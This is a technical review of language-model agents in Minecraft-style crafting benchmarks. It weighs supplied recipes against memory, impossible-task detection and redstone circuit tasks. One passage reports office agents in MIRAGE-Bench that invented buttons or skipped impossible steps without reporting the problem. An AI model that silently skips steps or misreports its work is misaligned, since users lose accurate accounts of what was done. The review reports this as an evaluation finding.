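ReAct did much better in an altered Mars world once it had the rules in its prompt. But most studies that supply recipes use the standard ones in an unaltered game. Models craft many more items with these recipes than without them. Since the recipes match what a model may already remember correctly, success alone doesn't show whether it used the text or its memory.

Supplying recipes that are wrong for the agent's world is a more revealing test. Lee and colleagues gave several agents a complete dependency graph of the standard game and then changed the rules. XENON still achieved many of its goals, while the other agents got stuck.

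### A crafting grid with a lookup

*Plancraft*, by Dagan, Keller and Lascarides, gives the agent an inventory and a target item to make in each puzzle, with no landscape to explore. Except in a set of deliberately unsolvable puzzles, the inventory contains everything the agent needs, plus 4, 8 or 16 kinds of unneeded item.

The agent has two basic actions. "Move" transfers a quantity of an item from one slot to another, and "smelt" turns an item into its smelted form. To make a green bed, for example, the agent smelts a cactus into green dye, moves the dye and a white bed into the grid, and moves the finished bed into its inventory. Each attempt ends after 30 steps.

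The agent fills the grid itself, so the record shows which ingredients it thought the recipe needed. Records from ADAM and XENON don't show this because their craft actions name only the product. Some recipes also require the ingredients to be in particular positions.

The researchers could add a "think" action, which lets the model write itself a note, and a "search" action, which looks up a recipe. The search uses the game's own files and always returns correct recipes, including where each ingredient goes, but it doesn't check what the agent is carrying. A search for an iron ingot returns three recipes, using an iron block, iron ore or nine nuggets, and the agent has to choose one it can make.

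The table shows the share of solvable puzzles that each model completed, and how often it searched when it could.

| Model | Move and smelt only | With thinking | With thinking and lookup | Searches per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.67 | 2.51 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 2.75 |
| Gemma 12B | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 1.85 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 1.93 |
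| Llama 8B | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 3.73 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.08 |

Llama 70B solved 26 of every hundred puzzles without the recipe lookup and 67 with it, so roughly 41 of the 67 successes depended on the lookup. The model could probably have solved most of the other 26 without it, so those successes could have come from either memory or the lookup.

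The lookup supplies a layout as well as a list of ingredients, and the layout may account for much of the gain. A model might correctly list eight planks for a chest but fail to leave the middle square empty. On recipes that depend on position, Llama 70B's success rate rose from 0.25 to 0.80, which could be due to either the ingredient list or the layout.

Smelting is a cleaner test because the ingredients don't have to be arranged in a grid. Llama 8B completed 18% of smelting puzzles without the lookup and 98% with it. In one printed attempt without the lookup, its plan for light grey glazed terracotta called for clay, concrete powder and water, and it spent its remaining steps trying to make them. With the lookup, the recipe showed that it only had to smelt the light grey terracotta it was already carrying.

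How often a model searches is a poor measure of how much it relies on its memory, because both worked examples in the prompt begin with a search and the model can copy that pattern. In a test with every optional action available, removing the examples reduced Llama 70B's searches from 2.42 to 1.63 per puzzle and its success rate from 0.65 to 0.53.

Qwen3, the only model in the group trained to reason at length before answering, searched less than once per puzzle and gained relatively little from the lookup. This may be because it had high confidence in memorized recipes, or because it was less likely to copy the examples.

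### Why the fine-tuned model rarely searched

Dagan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 8B on 1,145 solutions written by a planning program. The solutions contained only moves and smelts. This raised the model's success rate from 0.04 to 0.40, but adding the lookup then made almost no difference, because the model used it only about eight times per hundred puzzles.

One explanation is that the model now relied on memory. The training solutions included correct ingredients and positions for many items, so it needed a recipe book less. But the model still failed most puzzles with position-dependent recipes, where the lookup had helped Llama 70B a lot.

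Habit is a better explanation than improved recall of recipes, because the fine-tuned model also almost stopped using the think action. The original Llama 8B used it 11 times per puzzle when it had no lookup, and the fine-tuned version used it less than once in ten puzzles. Thinking doesn't supply recipes, so a model that recalled them better would still have reason to use it. The fine-tuned model also never declared a puzzle impossible, and its training included neither action.

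The recipes the model used must still have come largely from memory, since it so rarely looked one up. But it might have used a recipe if given one. The researchers could test this by inserting the recipe into the conversation without waiting for a search. A sharp rise in the success rate would show that the model could use a recipe but had not learned to look one up. Training it on solutions that include searches would be another test.

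The two versions of Llama 8B also show why success rates are a bad measure of how much a model relies on a recipe book. When both could look up recipes, the original model searched almost four times per puzzle and solved 22% of the puzzles, while the fine-tuned model hardly searched and solved 41%.

### Recipes listed in the prompt

An agent in TextCraft gets the recipes in its prompt, so it doesn't have to search for them. In *ADAPT*, Prasad, Koller and colleagues (2023) built the game from the recipes of Minecraft 1.16.5. For each task, the prompt lists every recipe needed to make the target item, plus up to ten that the agent doesn't need. The agent can collect raw materials with a "get" command, and it crafts an item by writing out both the item and its ingredients.

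The prompt allows substitutions within a category, so an agent can use dark oak planks in a recipe that asks for planks.

In early results, agents often failed even when they were given every recipe. Using GPT-3.5, Prasad and colleagues found that ReAct completed 27% of tasks with two levels of crafting and 2% of those with three. Their own method, which splits a task into smaller ones whenever an attempt fails, completed 78% and 39%. Both methods had the same recipes, so the difference came from how they organized the work.

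Training can produce an even larger improvement. *BiPACE* reports that Qwen2.5-7B completed 6.8% of tasks when prompted and 91.1% at its peak after reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives a reward for succeeding. A smaller 1.5-billion-parameter version went from 4.2% to 65.1%.

The untrained models were given the recipes in the prompt, so missing recipes can't explain their failures. Training may have made the models better at reading the list and keeping track of materials, or they may have memorized some of the recipes, since training and testing use the same ones. Changing the recipes in both the prompt and the game after training would help separate these explanations.

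Invented recipes also make agents rely less on memory. *Think Once, Act Fast* (2026) uses a version of TextCraft with synthetic recipes, which agents can inspect as they play. A model can't have read an invented recipe on a wiki, so it has to get the recipe from the game's text or work it out.

But training can remove that advantage. In *Think Once, Act Fast*, the 200 training tasks use the same items and crafting rules as the test tasks, so an agent could remember the invented recipes from training. Generating new recipes for every task would prevent this.

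Researchers could also keep the standard recipes and rename the items, though there appears to be no published Minecraft test of this kind. If a stone pickaxe became a "dax" and cobblestone became "wug", a model would have to read the recipe to learn what a dax required. Comparing its results on the same task with and without the renaming would show how much the usual names had helped.

### Withholding recipes from some agents

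*Collaborating Action by Action* (White, Nottingham and colleagues, 2025) introduces MineCollab, a benchmark in which teams of two to five agents craft, cook or build together in Minecraft. In some crafting tasks, certain agents can't see the recipe and have to get it from a teammate. This is meant to test teamwork rather than memory.

A cooking variant called Hell's Kitchen divides the recipes among the agents. One agent might have the recipe for a baked potato but be responsible for the cake, so it has to ask a teammate how to make the cake.

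Success fell by about 15% when agents had to pass on this information, and White and colleagues conclude that communication is a major weakness. Their examples include agents that never asked for the missing instructions and agents that received them but didn't carry them out.

The agents might also have remembered the recipes, because MineCollab uses the standard ones. If they had all recalled and used them perfectly, withholding the text should have mattered little. Performance fell, which suggests that memory did not fully replace the text, but the extra conversation could have caused some of the drop by wasting time or creating confusion.

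A team in which no agent receives a recipe would be a useful comparison. If it did as well as a team that had to share recipes, the shared text probably added little. The comparison wouldn't fully isolate memory, though, because agents can use a command that lists what they can craft from their current inventory. An agent with the right ingredients could use it to find out that it can craft a bookshelf, without remembering the recipe or asking for it.

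### A supplied graph and a learned one

Lee and colleagues measured how much correct recipes helped XENON in the unaltered game. They ran it in MineRL with the true dependency graph, then with the graph it had learned over 400 episodes of play. The table shows its success rates with each graph.

| Goals | Supplied graph | Learned graph |
|---|---|---|
| Wood | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Stone | 0.93 | 0.81 |
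| Iron | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| Gold | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Diamond | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Armour | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Redstone | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Overall | 0.79 | 0.54 |

Iron, armour and redstone account for more than four-fifths of the gap. XENON had learned none of the redstone recipes in MineRL, so it failed every redstone goal without the supplied graph. For gold, the learned graph worked as well as the supplied one, possibly because one of XENON's three hand-written plans was for a golden sword.

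XENON still did much better with the graph it learned through play than with only the model's initial guesses and the hand-written plans. In a related test without the routine that frees a stuck controller, its success rate across the seven groups averaged about 0.51 with the learned graph and about 0.25 without it.

All these results come from a version of MineRL in which ore appears near the agent more often than usual. With ore at its natural frequency, XENON's success rate on iron goals fell from 0.83 to 0.24, even with the correct graph, and it achieved none of the gold or diamond goals. The figure of 0.79 therefore depends on a modified world as well as accurate recipes, although the crafting rules were standard.

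The comparison also doesn't show that the language model followed the book over its memory, because a program reads XENON's graph and the model only helps choose actions.

Lee and colleagues also reran Optimus-1, an earlier Minecraft agent, with the same language model and the true graph. This setup gave the model more opportunity to ignore the supplied recipes, because it received the full list of required items and had to write a complete plan. The agent's overall success rate was 0.34.

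In 44% of the failed attempts, the plan left out something on the list, and in 37% it used the wrong action for an item. The figures for XENON were 0% and 2%. A model can therefore fail to use a correct recipe even when it is in the prompt. The model may have had a conflicting recipe in memory, but it could also have lost track of a long list.

### A correct graph in a world that changed

The more informative test used the text simulator, where XENON has a perfect controller. Lee and colleagues gave every agent the complete graph for the standard game, then applied their strongest level of recipe changes. They measured the share of the 67 goals each agent obtained in a single episode. Every agent chose its next goal by picking the unobtained goal it had attempted least.

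XENON obtained a much larger share than the others, including the agent that relied on prompted self-correction. As in the earlier tests, outdated recipes for basic tools such as the stone pickaxe blocked many later goals.

This test removes one of the main difficulties with the earlier experiments, in which agents started without many of the standard recipes, so gaps in their knowledge could explain many failures. In this test, the agents started with all the standard recipes. An agent that got stuck had the information to succeed in the standard game but could not adapt it to the altered one.

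The test can't show whether an agent was relying on the book or on the model's memory, because both give the old recipe. DECKARD was probably relying on the book, since it keeps a failing recipe without consulting the model. With prompted self-correction, a model that returned the old recipe could have recalled it or copied it from the prompt.

Removing the outdated book would help distinguish these explanations. Tang and colleagues made a similar comparison in Mars, where ReAct did worse with outdated rules in its prompt than with no written rules. Lee and colleagues also ran their agents without a complete standard graph, but they scored those tests differently, so the results aren't directly comparable.

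### Four combinations of book and world

The recipe book and the game can each be standard or altered. Suppose the altered recipe for a stone pickaxe takes three coal instead of three cobblestone. The agent remembers the standard recipe and is carrying both materials, along with sticks and a crafting table. The table lists what would happen on its first attempt in each case.

| Book | Game | If the agent follows the book | If the agent follows memory |
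|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | uses cobblestone and succeeds | uses cobblestone and succeeds |
| Standard | Altered | uses cobblestone and fails | uses cobblestone and fails |
| Altered | Altered | uses coal and succeeds | uses cobblestone and fails |
| Altered | Standard | uses coal and fails | uses cobblestone and succeeds |

When the book and the game both use standard recipes, you can't tell from the agent's choice where it got the recipe. Most of the results from *Plancraft* and TextCraft come from this setup. Comparing runs with and without the book can show that the text helps on average, as the lookup did for Llama 70B, but not where any particular recipe came from.

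When an agent has a book of standard recipes in an altered game, its first attempt is also uninformative, because the book and its memory lead to the same mistake. Later attempts show whether the agent can learn from failure. XENON did well in this setting, and Voyager faced a version of it when its error messages still gave the old recipes.

When the book and the game are both altered, an agent that uses coal on its first attempt is almost certainly following the book, because neither memory nor feedback would have led it to use coal. An agent that uses cobblestone may be relying on memory or may not have read the book, so the record should include whether it looked up the recipe. The Mars test with supplied rules used this combination, but it measured whole episodes rather than first attempts.

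When the book is altered but the game is standard, the result reverses, so an agent that trusts the book fails and one that trusts its memory succeeds. A higher success rate could therefore mean that the agent pays less attention to what it reads. An agent that tries coal because the book lists it, fails, and then switches to cobblestone has used memory as a sensible fallback.

Nottingham and colleagues' test of DECKARD with corrupted graphs came close to this last combination. But the test didn't involve the language model, so it couldn't show whether a model would rely on the graph or its own memory.

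When the book is altered, the instructions affect how to interpret a model's choice. TextCraft's prompt restricts the model to the listed recipes, so a model that chose coal might be following that instruction even if it would otherwise make the pickaxe from cobblestone. Without such an instruction, choosing cobblestone isn't necessarily a mistake, because a player who knows Minecraft well might reasonably suspect a misprint in the book.

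*Plancraft* and TextCraft would both suit an experiment that alters a few recipes in the text, the game, both or neither, because their agents specify the ingredients they use. Researchers could record the ingredients in each first attempt. TextCraft may already contain an accidental conflict. A worked example in its prompt lists a recipe that makes one stick from one plank, whereas the standard game makes four sticks from two planks. The agent in that example already has a stick, so it never has to choose between the two recipes.

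## Impossible crafting tasks

About one in six *Plancraft* puzzles has no solution, because the inventory lacks something the target item requires. The recipes are standard, so a model that remembers them perfectly can still fail if it doesn't check its plan against its inventory. When it could look up recipes, Llama 70B recognized most of these puzzles and rarely gave up on solvable ones. Several smaller models scored only slightly better than an agent that declares every puzzle impossible.

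### Taking away an ingredient

Dagan and colleagues made each impossible puzzle by generating an ordinary crafting task and removing key materials from the inventory. These puzzles make up 17% of the collection, including 20 of the 117 in the smaller test set they used for their results.

In some runs the model has an extra action, "impossible", which ends the attempt. Under the prompt, the model should use it only if it is certain that the task is impossible with the given inventory. Using this action is the only way to succeed on an unsolvable puzzle, but it results in immediate failure on a solvable one.

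A task can still be possible when an ingredient is missing, because the agent may be able to make it. Suppose the target is a stone pickaxe and the agent has three cobblestone but no sticks. It can still make sticks if it has planks, bamboo, or a log to turn into planks. To be certain that the task is impossible, the agent has to trace every route back to something that it neither has nor can make. A model that knows only the usual recipe for sticks might overlook the bamboo and give up too early.

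### The score for always giving up

*Plancraft* scores these decisions with F1, which combines two measures:

- **Precision** is the share of the model's "impossible" declarations that are correct.
- **Recall** is the share of the impossible puzzles that the model declares impossible.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that declares all 117 puzzles impossible has a recall of 1, because it catches all 20 impossible ones. Its precision is 20/117, or about 0.17, so its F1 is 2 × 0.17 × 1 / 1.17, or about 0.29. An agent that declared puzzles impossible at random would score lower on average. A model therefore has to beat 0.29 to show that it is using any information about the puzzle.

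The table shows results for models that could think and, in most cases, look up recipes. The last two columns give the share of solvable puzzles each model completed, first without and then with the option to declare a puzzle impossible.

| Model | F1 | Solvable puzzles given up | Success without the option | Success with the option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.71 | 8% | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.45 | 51% | 0.52 | 0.48 |
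| GPT-4o-mini | 0.39 | 60% | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.38 | 68% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 12B | 0.36 | 71% | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Llama 8B | 0.32 | 85% | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned | 0.00 | none | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Llama 70B, no lookup | 0.45 | 43% | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 30B, no lookup | 0.37 | 71% | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 27B, no lookup | 0.34 | 82% | 0.20 | 0.16 |

The percentages for giving up come from the average number of times each model used the "impossible" action. The paper doesn't specify which puzzles these averages cover, but Llama 70B's figures are consistent with its F1 only if the averages exclude the impossible set.

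On that reading, we can estimate how many impossible puzzles each model identified. Llama 8B identified nearly all 20, but it gave up on about 82 of the 97 solvable ones. Its score of 0.32 is close to the baseline because it gave up on almost every puzzle. Llama 70B identified only about 15 of the 20, but it gave up on just eight solvable puzzles.

### Why the lookup helps

Without the lookup, Llama 70B correctly gave up on about 18 impossible puzzles, slightly more than with it, but also gave up on about 42 solvable ones. With the lookup, it gave up on fewer solvable puzzles, which raised its precision from about 0.30 to 0.66 and therefore its F1 from 0.45 to 0.71.

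A model that doesn't know a recipe can easily conclude, wrongly, that a task is impossible. Once it has the recipe, it can compare the ingredients with its inventory and look up the recipes for any that are missing. But the lookup helps only if the model uses it. When Qwen3 could also give up, it searched only about 15 times per hundred puzzles, and its F1 was almost the same with the lookup as without it.

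Searching isn't enough either, since Llama 8B searched almost twice per puzzle and still gave up on most of them. In the puzzle about light grey glazed terracotta, it looked up the recipe and was carrying the light grey terracotta it had to smelt. It then declared the task impossible, explaining that it had no light grey terracotta, "only a single light_gray_terracotta", which was in the wrong slot for smelting. The slot it treated as correct is the output slot, where players can't put items. The same model solved this puzzle when it could look up recipes but couldn't give up.

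The model made its mistake when it compared the recipe with its inventory. Poor recall can't explain this failure, because the correct recipe was in the conversation.

A model can correctly declare a task impossible without ruling out every route. In another example, Llama 8B had to make a diorite wall, and the lookup returned a recipe that takes six diorite. The model had none and correctly declared the task impossible, but it never looked up whether it could make diorite, which players can craft from cobblestone and nether quartz. It also recalled having crafted andesite earlier, although that happened in a worked example in its prompt and not in this puzzle.

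### The cost of being able to give up

Every model with the lookup except the fine-tuned one completed fewer solvable puzzles when it could declare puzzles impossible. Llama 8B and Qwen3 had the largest drops in completion rate, at ten percentage points each. The paper's text gives Qwen3's drop as 0.30, but its results table shows a fall from 0.30 to 0.20. The fine-tuned Llama 8B never declared a puzzle impossible, so its completion rate did not fall and its F1 score was zero.

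These losses are much smaller than the number of puzzles the models gave up on. Llama 8B abandoned 85% of the solvable puzzles, but it would have failed most of them anyway. Llama 70B without the lookup abandoned 43%, and its success rate didn't change. Many of the solvable puzzles declared impossible may therefore be ones where the model was stuck, even though the prompt reserves that declaration for tasks that are certainly impossible.

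Giving up early also saves computation, which is a benefit when the agent would have failed anyway. Llama 8B used an average of about 15,400 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per puzzle with the option to give up, and 63,000 without it.

But Llama 8B also abandoned easy puzzles it could solve. Its success rate on smelting puzzles fell from 98% to 66% once it was allowed to give up. Llama 70B still completed all of them.

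The prompt also affected how readily models gave up. Without the worked examples, Llama 70B abandoned 17% of solvable puzzles, up from 8%, and its F1 fell from 0.71 to 0.58. Both examples that Dagan and colleagues print end with a finished item, which may lead a model to look for a solution before giving up.

A small change would make these puzzles a better test of memory. Suppose the game and the lookup both use the coal recipe for a stone pickaxe, and the agent has coal and sticks but no cobblestone. An agent that relies on its memory should declare the task impossible, while one that follows the lookup should make the pickaxe. If the agent had cobblestone and sticks but no coal, the one relying on memory should try to make the pickaxe, and the one following the lookup should declare the task impossible. No test of this kind appears to have been published.

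### Ingredients that don't exist

An agent can also face an impossible step because its own model predicted a recipe with an ingredient that doesn't exist, as happened with some of the recipes Qwen2.5-VL-7B predicted for XENON. For example, if a predicted recipe for a stone pickaxe included a "stone handle", a planner following it would try to get the handle first. It would never try to craft the pickaxe, even if it already had the cobblestone and sticks.

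Lee and colleagues tested whether each agent had learned the correct requirements for 12 items by the end of its training in MineRL. The guessed recipes for these items depended on an invented item, either directly or through other ingredients. XENON scored 0.33, and the other four agents scored zero.

According to the table's caption, these figures are the number of items learned out of 12, which would mean XENON learned a third of one item on average. The figure is more likely a ratio, so XENON probably learned four of the 12. In a companion table covering 51 items that agents couldn't obtain from their starting knowledge, XENON's 0.51 is explicitly a share, or about 26 items.

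In that companion table, DECKARD and the agent with prompted self-correction each learned roughly 13 of the 51 items. The 51 should include the 12 items that depended on inventions, since no agent could obtain those by following the original guesses. If so, these two agents learned roughly a third of the other 39 items and none of the 12.

This suggests that agents recover less easily from invented ingredients than from ordinary mistakes. If a recipe leaves out a real ingredient, the agent may still succeed because it happens to be carrying some, but an invented ingredient stops the plan before such luck can help.

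The adapted ADAM's zero is not evidence about invented items, because it never tried to make anything new in MineRL.

XENON recovered because its correction rules eventually remove a persistently unobtainable item from the recipes that depend on it. These rules don't establish that the item is invented, because a real item with the wrong recipe produces the same "failed" message as an invented one.

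The controller probably limited XENON too. XENON learned nearly all the goals in the text simulator, so if it started with similar guesses, it must have learned most of the goals there that depended on invented items.

The recipe search in *Plancraft* returns an error when it finds no recipe under a given name, which would help an agent detect an invented ingredient such as a stone handle. But raw materials such as logs have no crafting recipe either, so the agent would still have to determine whether the ingredient is something it could collect.

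Similar mistakes occur outside games. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) includes office-software tasks that refer to items missing from the page, such as a "Company Eye" column. Some agents invented buttons, clicked on the wrong element or skipped the impossible step instead of reporting the problem.

### Newer tests of when to stop

No one appears to have published separate results for a leading 2026 model on *Plancraft*'s impossible puzzles. The closest recent evidence comes from agents that use software tools. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) ran three strong models on ordinary tasks, identified the tools that every successful run had used, and then removed those tools, much as *Plancraft* removes ingredients. People checked 283 of the resulting tasks and confirmed that over 94% were impossible.

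Before starting each task, a model had to decide whether the task was feasible. GPT-5.5 went ahead with 23.5% of the impossible tasks, and Qwen3.5-9B with 73.9%. Most models in *Plancraft* made the opposite error and were too quick to stop.

The percentages equal one minus recall, so they don't penalize a model for giving up on feasible tasks. By this measure alone, Llama 8B on *Plancraft* would look better than GPT-5.5 does here, because Llama 8B missed almost none of the impossible puzzles. The two sets of tasks are too different to compare directly, but the example shows why a test also has to count how often a model gives up on feasible tasks.

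Some models in Cheng and colleagues' tests gave the correct answer even though the necessary tools were missing. The researchers treat this as a sign that the models had overfitted to the datasets, which would mean they were recalling answers instead of working them out. Memory can't produce a success this way in *Plancraft*, because the game won't create an item without its ingredients.

Dividing the work between a planner and an executor cut the average rate of wrongly going ahead from 54.6% to 17.5%. *Agents that Matter* (2026) uses a similar division in *Plancraft*, with separate agents for moving, smelting and crafting. All of them can look up recipes, but only a "validator" can declare the target impossible, so an agent stuck on one step cannot end the whole attempt.

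Deciding when to stop is harder in the full game. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) describes a Minecraft planner that instructed its controller to gather wood in a desert with no trees. The controller searched until it ran out of time. Declaring the entire task impossible would also have been a mistake, because the agent might have found wood by travelling to a forest.

*Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) distinguishes tasks that are clearly infeasible at the start from "traps", where the obstacle appears only after the agent begins work. The impossible tasks in *Plancraft* mostly belong to the first group, because the agent can see its whole inventory and look up the recipes before it moves anything. In the desert, evidence builds up slowly as the search fails, and the agent has to decide when to conclude that the task is impossible.

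Even when everything is visible, an agent may need to know more than which objects are present to recognize an impossible goal. In the text game used in *MAGELLAN* (2025), 80% of the goals an agent could be given are impossible. The agent can rule out some of them, such as grasping a rabbit when there is no rabbit, by checking the scene. To rule out others, such as growing a desk, it has to know or learn that furniture doesn't grow.

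## Unfamiliar mechanisms and newer models

Minecraft players can also build electrical circuits, and designing them takes more than a list of recipes. *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, April 2026) introduces SciCrafter, a set of tasks in which agents build circuits that light lamps in set patterns. The best model completed about a quarter of the tasks, and short hints about what to investigate roughly doubled its score.

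SciCrafter uses Minecraft's standard rules, so a low score doesn't show that a model keeps applying those rules after they have changed. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published SciCrafter scores for newer models, or a test of the leading 2026 models on altered Minecraft recipes.

### How redstone works

Players lay redstone dust on the ground as wire. Pressing a button powers the block it sits on, and dust beside that block carries the signal to devices such as lamps. The signal has a maximum strength of 15 and loses one unit per block of dust, so it travels at most 15 blocks.

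A component called a repeater restores the signal to full strength, but it works in only one direction and adds a delay of 0.1 to 0.4 seconds. Dust never connects diagonally, but it connects to its neighbours in the four compass directions, including other dust, so two wires laid side by side become one.

### One task from start to finish

SciCrafter has five kinds of task. The agent has to light all the lamps at once, do the same with a branching layout, light them in a timed sequence, light lamps at different distances at the same time, or keep them lit for a set time. Each kind has five levels, with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 lamps.

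In the easiest version of the first kind, the agent starts in a flat, empty area with unlimited supplies of a few components. It runs in Claude Code, a general-purpose program for coding agents, and places blocks with text commands. It might put a button on a stone block, run dust from the stone in four directions and place a lamp at the end of each line.

The agent then presses the button and reads which blocks changed. The feedback doesn't show whether the circuit meets the requirements, so the agent has to notice problems itself, such as a lamp that stayed dark. It can test its work up to 50 times. After it submits the circuit, a program presses the button and checks the lamps 20 times a second. All four must light within 0.05 seconds of each other.

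This design stops working as the number of lamps grows. Eight lamps need branches that split again, because four straight lines can't reach them all. With 16, the signal may fade before it reaches the farthest lamps, and with 32, crowded wires can connect by accident. With 64, the agent needs repeaters. Even the shortest repeater delay is longer than the 0.05 seconds allowed, so every path must have the same delay.

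A memorized four-lamp circuit is therefore not enough for the harder levels, although a model could still have memorized the principles behind a larger one. Larger circuits also offer more chances to misplace a block. In one 32-lamp example, all 112 pieces of dust and all the lamps are in the right place, but the button is on glass instead of stone. Glass doesn't conduct the signal, so every lamp stays dark.

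### Four abilities and three kinds of help

Zhou and colleagues divide the work into four abilities: identifying what one doesn't know, finding it out by experiment, recording the findings in a usable form, and applying them. They tested the first three by supplying help and measuring how much scores rose:

- **Hints** name a topic to investigate, such as "Signal-Strength-Decay", without explaining it.
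- **A "scientist" agent** answers questions from the main agent, such as how long a stone button stays pressed. It follows a template for controlled experiments and repeats each one three times. Its tests count towards the limit of 50.
- **A format for notes** requires each finding to include a claim, the evidence for it, its limits and an example.

They attributed the failures that remained to the fourth ability, applying knowledge, which includes spatial reasoning and writing code.

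The table shows the April 2026 results from eight attempts at each of the 25 tasks. Agents started at the easiest level and kept their experience as they moved up. The scientist's gains are in addition to those from hints and include the effect of the note format. No model solved a 64-lamp task even with all the help, so the last column covers only the other four levels. All figures are percentages of all attempts. Each row adds up to 80, and the 64-lamp failures make up the other 20.

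| Model | Success without help | Gain from hints | Further gain from scientist | Remaining failures, up to 32 lamps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.0 | 26.5 | 11.5 | 16.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.5 | 25.5 | 9.0 | 20.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23.0 | 22.5 | 7.5 | 27.0 |
| Grok-4 | 22.5 | 20.0 | 14.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.0 | 25.0 | 13.0 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.5 | 24.0 | 13.0 | 24.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 14.0 | 15.0 | 14.0 | 37.0 |
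| Qwen3-32B | 10.5 | 27.0 | 9.0 | 33.5 |

According to the paper's abstract, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 plateau at about 26%, but Opus 4.5 scored 21%. With 200 attempts per model, chance could explain that difference, but it is much less likely to explain the large gains that every model made with hints.

The researchers compared note formats only with Gemini 3 Pro. With hints and the scientist, it completed 58.0% of tasks when it could summarize findings in any format, and 64.0% with the required format. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size too.

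### Which obstacle was largest

The paper counts the 64-lamp tasks as failures to apply knowledge. With that classification, applying knowledge is the largest obstacle for every model, accounting for 36 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 57 for Qwen2.5-72B.

Leaving those tasks out changes the result for the strongest models. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 each gained more from hints than they lost to the remaining failures, so knowing what to investigate was their largest measured obstacle. The other five models lost more to the remaining failures than they gained from hints, though only slightly more for Qwen3-235B. This fits the paper's view that choosing the right question becomes a more important limit as models improve. Smaller models also have this problem, since Qwen3-32B gained the most from hints, but they fail more often for other reasons too.

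The *SciCrafter* project page describes the mistakes that different models made. Grok-4 and GLM-4.7 typically placed repeaters backwards, which leaves 24 of 32 lamps dark in the demonstration circuit. The smaller Qwen models often ran one long wire without repeaters, so the signal faded. Models at every level, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, built circuits that looked right but didn't power some of the lamps. The researchers don't report how often each mistake occurred.

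The hints may also have worked by prompting recall. The hint for 64 lamps, "Repeater-Signal-Regeneration", names both the component and what it does. A model that had read about redstone could remember the rest without experimenting. The scientist could also read a basic Minecraft wiki, so some of its gains may have come from supplied text. Giving agents the hints but no chance to test their circuits would help show how much they could do from memory.

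Gemini 3 Pro's results are better evidence that some agents learned from play. The model completed 26.0% of tasks when it could use its experience from easier levels, but 15.5% when it started each task afresh. A model that already remembered everything it needed would have gained little from that experience. Qwen3-32B gained nothing, scoring 10.5% with earlier experience and 11.0% without it, perhaps because it had few successes to build on.

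### Why this differs from an altered recipe

When an experimenter changes the stone pickaxe recipe from cobblestone to coal, an agent has to stop relying on a recipe that used to be correct. In SciCrafter, redstone works as usual, so a model's accurate recall of it still helps.

A model may know that a redstone signal fades along dust and that repeaters add delay, but still fail to find a layout that lights 64 lamps at the same time. It may also have gaps in its knowledge or make mistakes while building. None of these failures involves choosing an old rule over new evidence, so a score of 26% is no reason to expect a model to keep trying cobblestone after the recipe has changed to coal.

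Changing how redstone behaves would make the two tests more alike. Suppose the signal lost two units per block instead of one. A first attempt with 14 blocks of dust between repeaters would be reasonable, but an agent that kept using that spacing after the far lamps stayed dark would probably be relying on the standard rule. The researchers plan to add randomized rules, but all their published scores come from the standard game.

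### Newer models in the standard game

The developers of the leading models in SciCrafter have since released newer ones. The studies that altered Minecraft's recipes used older or smaller models. The closest test of 2026 models is *OntoAct*, which reran the altered Crafter worlds with GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon appear to have no published scores with altered recipes in either game.

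Newer models can get much further in standard Minecraft than crafting a diamond pickaxe. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, October 2026) reports that four agents defeated the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss, in just over 27 hours. The agents wrote 2,783 programs and died 605 times. Their instructions contained no game strategy, but the model had learned a great deal about Minecraft in training. Faldor and colleagues state that the run doesn't test whether the model could play a game it had never seen.

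The agents still had to learn some things as they played. Nineteen minutes in, one of them warned the others about a quirk in how Mineflayer crafts items, and 655 later programs used a fix for it. An agent team can evidently spread a correction about crafting, but working around a software quirk is different from giving up a familiar recipe.

The same set-up would suit an altered-recipe test. The researchers recorded every program and its output, so they could count how often an agent tried cobblestone again after it had failed. The test wouldn't need a 27-hour run, because the team had iron tools within two hours.

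Other recent Minecraft benchmarks measure different abilities. *EviCraft*, from November 2026, tests six open models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, on finding things they can't see. *MineExplorer*, from May 2026, filters out tasks that depend on Minecraft's own rules. This reduces the advantage of remembering recipes but doesn't test whether a model can override the recipes it remembers.

*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, November 2026) tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, on two sets of *Plancraft* puzzles, labelled "seen" and "unseen". Without notes from earlier attempts, the model scored 72.3 on the seen set and 56.3 on the unseen set. With notes linked to the original records of play, it scored 93.3 and 81.3. The gains show that even a newer model could still learn useful information from play when the recipes were unaltered.

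Notes can also mislead an agent. Another method, which keeps a list of general rules without links to the original records, lowered the "unseen" score from 56.3 to 51.0. Such a link might also have helped the Crafter agent that saved a false plan for getting wood.

### Newer models and invented recipes

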